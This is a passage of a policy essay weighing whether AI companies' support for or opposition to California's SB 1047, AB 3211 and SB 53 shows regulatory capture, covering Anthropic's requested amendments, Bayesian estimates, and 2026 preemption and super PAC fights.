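The second motive was plausible for the bill's original version, which required AI providers to put hidden, hard-to-remove watermarks in their systems' output, including text. OpenAI had reportedly kept a text watermark unreleased for about a year. By OpenAI's own measure it was 99.9 per cent effective, and no other company was known to have anything similar. But later amendments limited the requirement to images, video and audio, so the text watermark would no longer have given OpenAI an advantage. It is unclear whether OpenAI offered its support before or after that change.

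Even the amended AB 3211 looks more like the kind of regulation Stigler described than SB 1047 does. It covered AI companies of any size, so OpenAI was supporting a bill that applied to small competitors while opposing one that exempted them. The burden on those competitors was probably light, since they could rely on someone else's detection tool. OpenAI's position was at least consistent with its letter, which had suggested that states work on deepfakes and leave catastrophic risks to the federal government. Mowshowitz found that distinction unconvincing, because AB 3211 would have affected the whole country, as SB 1047 would have.

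Mowshowitz's argument is limited because OpenAI's opposition is evidence about SB 1047 and cannot show that the company would refuse a licence if Congress offered one. But anyone who says that OpenAI was holding out for a better deal should be able to identify that deal. OpenAI's letter neither praised a federal licensing bill nor asked Wiener to add a licence to his. If a company's support for a bill counts as evidence of capture, and its opposition as evidence that it wants a different bill, then nothing it does could count against the capture theory.

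### A regulator that somebody else captures

The companies' opposition does not address a worry raised by Dean Ball, a policy analyst who also opposed SB 1047. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), he assumed that within ten or twenty years AI would threaten the incomes of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that those groups would pressure regulators. He then imagined working at the Frontier Model Division, the new state office in the bill's June text. If no catastrophes occurred, its staff would have little to do except file safety paperwork, and they would want to prove their worth.

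Suppose that parents begin teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils. The teachers' unions complain to legislators, who turn to the one agency that knows about frontier models. The agency has no power over education, but it can reexamine the AI developer's safety certificate, decide that the developer has not given "reasonable assurance" against disaster, and encourage the Attorney General to sue. Grateful legislators then give the agency more staff and wider powers.

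This resembles capture after enactment, except that people outside the industry do the capturing. AI companies would be the victims, so we would expect them to oppose the bill if Ball was right. He also thought ordinary capture by the industry was quite likely, since fees from AI companies would have paid the Division's staff.

The August amendments removed much of what worried Ball. They abolished the Division, which could have lowered the threshold for fine-tuned models without limit, and added the $10 million floor. Mowshowitz considered the matter closed, but Ball objected in *What Comes After SB 1047?* (2024) that the final bill would still have created a safety auditing industry and a regulator to oversee it.

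Ball was right that some risk remained, but the Board of Frontier Models would have been of little use to a teachers' union, because its guidance on preventing risks was optional. The union would have done better to ask the legislature for a new law, which it could do with or without SB 1047. One of Ball's readers argued that after a scandal, politicians with no existing agency to turn to might write a much worse law.

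### Why people warn of catastrophe

The capture objection is about people's motives for warning of AI catastrophe, and a fight over one state bill is limited evidence of those motives. Many of the people giving the warnings do not run AI companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, both supported SB 1047, and OpenAI's conduct is no evidence about their motives.

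Regulatory capture is only one cynical explanation for why AI companies talk about catastrophe. They might also do it to make their products sound powerful or to distract lawmakers. Lovely quotes Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who sees talk of existential risk as "a play to take all the air out of the room" and so prevent meaningful action on present harms. Someone who holds either view would expect the companies to fight a binding law. Their opposition to SB 1047 therefore counts against the theory that they wanted regulation, but not against these two explanations.

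But the distraction theory has its own problem, because warnings of catastrophe led to a bill with audits, fines and whistleblower protections, which the companies had to spend the summer fighting. If they meant the warnings to distract regulators with far-fetched risks, the plan backfired. Lovely's simpler explanation is that the leaders of these companies sincerely believe their products could be dangerous, but also want to keep writing their own rules because it makes them more money.

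### How far the evidence should move us

Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the opposition matters to each version of the charge. Suppose there is initially a 50 per cent chance that large AI companies sought SB 1047 for their own profit (capture by design). If they did, public opposition from OpenAI and Google would be very surprising, so suppose its probability is 0.1. If they did not, opposition would be normal, since companies usually dislike laws that regulate them, so suppose its probability is 0.8. Given the opposition, the probability of capture by design falls to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.05 / 0.45, or about 11 per cent.

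Opposition is weaker evidence against capture by effect. A company may well oppose a law that would entrench it, as the GDPR case suggests, so the first figure, the probability of opposition to such a law, should be much higher, say 0.6.

| Claim | Chance of opposition if the claim is true | Chance of opposition if it is false | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies sought SB 1047 to profit from it (capture by design) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 50% | 11% |
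| SB 1047 would have entrenched large companies (capture by effect) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 50% | 43% |
| Companies warn of catastrophe to get some protective law, not necessarily this one | 0.5 | 0.8 | 50% | 38% |

The third row covers the possibility that OpenAI was waiting for a law it liked better. Readers can put in their own figures. The result also depends on the starting probability, so someone who began 80 per cent sure of capture by design would still be 33 per cent sure after the first update.

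Running the calculation once for OpenAI and again for Google would be wrong because the two companies' decisions were not independent. It would push the probability of capture by design below 2 per cent. OpenAI wrote in its letter that it was joining "other AI labs" in opposing the bill, so its opposition partly followed theirs.

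## Anthropic's conditional support, and the charge that Anthropic sought capture

Mowshowitz's argument from opposition doesn't cover a company that came to favor the bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes directly with OpenAI and Google, first refused to support SB 1047. It persuaded legislators to rewrite much of the bill, then told the governor that it was probably worth having. Anyone who suspects large AI companies of wanting regulation for their own profit can more easily use Anthropic's conduct as evidence than OpenAI's letter.

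### The letter of July 2024

Anthropic (2024) set out its terms on 23 July in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It called its position "support if amended" and said it would "not support the bill as it currently stands". It promised support only if legislators made every change it listed. If they made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the result.

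Anthropic agreed with the bill's aims. It wrote that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, and it liked the idea of safety and security protocols, which resembled its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It had applied that policy to two product launches and thought such a policy was a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to spend $100 million training a model.

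Anthropic mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement. The July version of the bill let the state seek large penalties from a developer over an inadequate protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol looked like. Its own leaders had spent months drafting one, and the first launch still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic also argued that a new agency that had never built a frontier model might well impose its mistakes on everyone.

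Anthropic wanted each company to write and publish its own protocol, with the state stepping in only if a company failed to have or follow one, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a terrorist did the damage. Courts would not blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on a laptop, Anthropic wrote, because the maker could not have prevented it, whereas an AI developer can train a model to refuse.

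Liability is a limited deterrent because a company cannot pay more than it has. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* imagined a developer worth $5 billion. The developer has a strong reason to avoid causing $1 billion of damage, but a $400 billion catastrophe would cost it no more than a $5 billion one. The post argued that lawsuits brought before any harm occurred were the bill's main way of preventing catastrophes, and that Anthropic's proposed changes were not what one would expect from a company chiefly worried about human extinction.

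### What the August amendments adopted

Wiener announced the amendments on 15 August. He said they did "not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. In *AI #78*, Mowshowitz noted the outcome of each request in Anthropic's letter. The table lists the main requests, with some of his outcomes corrected against the amended bill.

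| Anthropic's request | Outcome | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow pre-harm enforcement | Mostly adopted: fines required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could still seek a court order earlier | Helps all covered developers; weakens the bill |
| Count the quality of a protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Adopted | Helps developers with good protocols, including Anthropic |
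| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though an existing agency took over some of its powers | Helps all covered developers; weakens the bill |
| Drop uniform pricing of computing power and models | Adopted | Helps large sellers, including Anthropic |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Refused | Helps cloud companies; weakens the bill |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Partly adopted | Helps all covered developers; weakens the bill |
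| Remove criminal penalties | Adopted | Helps all covered developers |
| Exempt fine-tuning below $10 million or 10 per cent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly adopted: $10 million only | Helps smaller companies |
| Publish redacted protocols | Adopted | Adds transparency |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | Refused | Helps all covered developers; weakens the bill |

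By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic got three of its six major requests outright and most of two others. It got five of its nine minor requests in full and three in part. He later estimated that Anthropic had received at least 75 per cent of what it wanted, weighted by importance. Anthropic told the governor that the new bill was "halfway" between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed.

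Two of Mowshowitz's marks look generous. He counted the whistleblower request as mostly granted, but Anthropic had wanted to protect only reports of false statements or of failures to follow a protocol, and the amended bill still protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The whistleblower change described in Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, mostly spared contractors some paperwork. Mowshowitz also counted a request about the definition of critical harm as fully granted, although the bill kept the catch-all category that Anthropic had asked legislators to remove.

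Still, his figure seems closer on the most important issues. Anthropic's letter was mainly about penalties before any harm occurred and the agency that would have set the standards. Anthropic got most of what it wanted on penalties and nearly all of what it wanted on the agency. Brookings called the limit on lawsuits before harm the most significant amendment to the bill. Gary Marcus, who had warned the Senate about trusting the big companies, complained that the law could now basically be used only after something really bad had happened. That slightly overstates it, since a court could still have ordered a negligent developer to stop.

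### Amodei's letter to the governor

On 21 August, the day OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". He thought companies like his could manage the compliance burden, and said the bill would largely exempt smaller players.

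He feared that the audits might bring back pre-harm enforcement, because a state agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would then have to judge whether a developer had taken "reasonable care". He also disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and listed the requests that legislators had refused.

Amodei also addressed OpenAI's main argument. He accepted that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time. He thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

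Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said publicly that the letter was a view of the bill's costs and benefits, not an endorsement. Mowshowitz thought the letter's details were favourable enough for a full endorsement. Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if it got everything it asked for, so calling the result "halfway" may also have made it easier for the company not to endorse the bill.

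### Which requests would have helped Anthropic against rivals

Most of Anthropic's requests would have helped every company the bill covered, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, by weakening it. If Anthropic was seeking capture, it was doing so through weaker rules. A company that hoped to use the state against newcomers would have had little reason to abolish the new regulator, the part of the bill most likely to grow.

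Anthropic's request about fine-tuning would have helped startups. Under its formula, a company fine-tuning someone else's $1 billion model could have spent up to $100 million, ten times the bill's limit, before it had any duties.

The pricing request is more suspicious, because uniform prices would have stopped sellers such as Anthropic from favouring some customers. But there were legitimate reasons to drop the rule. The LessWrong post, which was generally critical of Anthropic's letter, interpreted the rule as forcing anyone with a large computing cluster to sell access to it. Calvin writes that both startups and larger companies had raised concerns about the rule.

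The best evidence that Anthropic sought capture is its request about safety protocols, because courts could have compared a newcomer's protocol with Anthropic's, which Anthropic says was the industry's first. Anthropic was also already doing most of what the bill required, so it would have paid less than others to comply.

Even so, the company most exposed would have been a big one that had neglected safety, since only big companies train models that cost $100 million. Amodei complained to Newsom that some companies had no safety protocol and that nothing stopped others from misleading the public about theirs. Anthropic clearly stood to gain if the law made its competitors spend what it was already spending. But this private benefit is capture only if the public loses by it, and the public may well want those companies to have protocols.

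### The charge of an Anthropic plot

Some opponents read Amodei's letter as an admission that Anthropic sought regulatory capture. One portrayed the bill as the company's plot and called for a boycott of Anthropic in a post with more than 600,000 views. Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, warned Anthropic that its customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was.

The dates count against the theory that Anthropic was secretly behind the bill, because five months after Wiener introduced it, Anthropic was still refusing to support it. If the theory were true, Anthropic would hardly have asked publicly, in a letter opponents could quote, to remove the bill's regulator and most of its penalties. Mowshowitz, who knew people involved, said he could directly assure readers that the theory was false, though readers who distrust him will not find that conclusive. Tan's warning is better evidence,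 because startups buy access to Claude, and the letter would cost Anthropic money if they really did take their business elsewhere.

Elon Musk got similar treatment when he backed the bill in a post on 26 August, calling the decision "a tough call" that would upset some people. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joked that Musk's plan was to leave California and then support a law that would hurt the state. But xAI was still in California, and moving to Texas would not by itself have exempted it from the bill. Another opponent, Bindu Reddy, thought instead that the bill would hurt xAI, because she believed it had caught up with its rivals by using open-source work. She asked why Musk would support the bill.

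A selfish motive is easy to find after the fact, so the capture theory isn't very useful unless it predicts what a company will ask for. A company seeking protection would want a licence requirement or some other fixed cost that small rivals can't afford, no exemptions for those rivals, and a regulator with the power to keep them out. Anthropic did roughly the opposite on all three in 2024. The charge that it sought capture would be much stronger if it had asked legislators to lower the $100 million threshold or to make every fine-tuner hire an auditor.

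### SB 53 and the argument with David Sacks

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, Wiener's disclosure bill. It explicitly called its position an endorsement, which it had not done with SB 1047. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53.

Other companies were less supportive. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the industry was still pushing back, mostly in private meetings at Wiener's office, with complaints about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make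 the number of bills go down".

Legislators had meanwhile removed the outside audits and raised the annual revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Developers now had to report incidents to the state within 15 days, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024.

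So Anthropic endorsed a bill that was already close to what it wanted and required little that it wasn't already doing. It praised the exemptions for smaller companies and said the bill would create "a level playing field", since competition might otherwise tempt laboratories to cut back on safety and disclosure. A California State Senate press release from Wiener's office used the same phrase. Anthropic also asked that developers give more detail about their tests and that regulators have the power to update the rules, but it did not ask for the audits to be restored.

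The endorsement by itself is weak evidence of motive, because a company that sincerely feared catastrophe would also have endorsed the bill. Suppose a company seeking capture had a 90 per cent chance of endorsing it, and a sincerely worried company had an 80 per cent chance. Someone who began 50 per cent sure that Anthropic was seeking capture should then be about 53 per cent sure after the endorsement. The contents of the bill matter far more, and a law that exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties is a weak barrier to entry.

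In October 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

Amodei replied in a public statement that month. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said Anthropic preferred a national standard.

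SB 53's exemption for small companies is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to burden startups. The argument that startups are Anthropic's customers is weaker, because the startups that buy Claude are mostly not the ones trying to replace it. A large AI company could profit from small customers and still want to keep out a new laboratory. But a well-funded new laboratory with little revenue would be exempt from most of SB 53, while Anthropic had to comply with all of it. Sacks's broader complaint, that different laws in many states would be hard on small firms, is reasonable in general but is a weak objection to a law that mostly exempts them.

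### Preemption and election money in 2026

By 2026 much of the fight was over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would require OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind to undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

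Google was among the companies lobbying Congress for preemption, according to Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026). The CCIA, one of the trade associations that asked Newsom for a veto in 2024, was still arguing for a single national rulebook in late November. By then technology companies had lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

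A Senate draft in September went further than the House one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws but also imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A power to block models is closer to the licence that Altman proposed in 2023 than anything in SB 1047, so a company's position on it would be a better test of the capture theory, particularly if the company asked for narrower or wider exemptions.

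Anthropic's own lobbying also became more contentious. Gold reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (2026) that a bill the company had drafted leaked in October, and that the backlash put it on the defensive.

The companies' leaders and investors were also spending heavily on the midterm elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and favored light regulation and a single national rulebook. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors. Meta set up its own super PAC in California in 2025, which Transformer described as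 an effort to discourage AI regulation.

Public First, on the other side, wanted stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections, though such a gift can free up other money for them.

The two networks clashed most directly in June's Democratic primary for a New York House seat. One candidate, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts their combined spending on him slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Over the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate races.

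Anthropic and its chief executive were thus paying to promote regulation. Both capture by design and a sincere fear of catastrophe would predict this, so the spending alone does not show which motive was at work. The other network's donors are better evidence about capture. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and had warned that SB 1047 would hand the market to big technology companies, while OpenAI is one of the companies that would supposedly have gained. If safety rules mainly protected leading laboratories from startups, Brockman and Andreessen should have been funding opposite sides, but they funded the same one.
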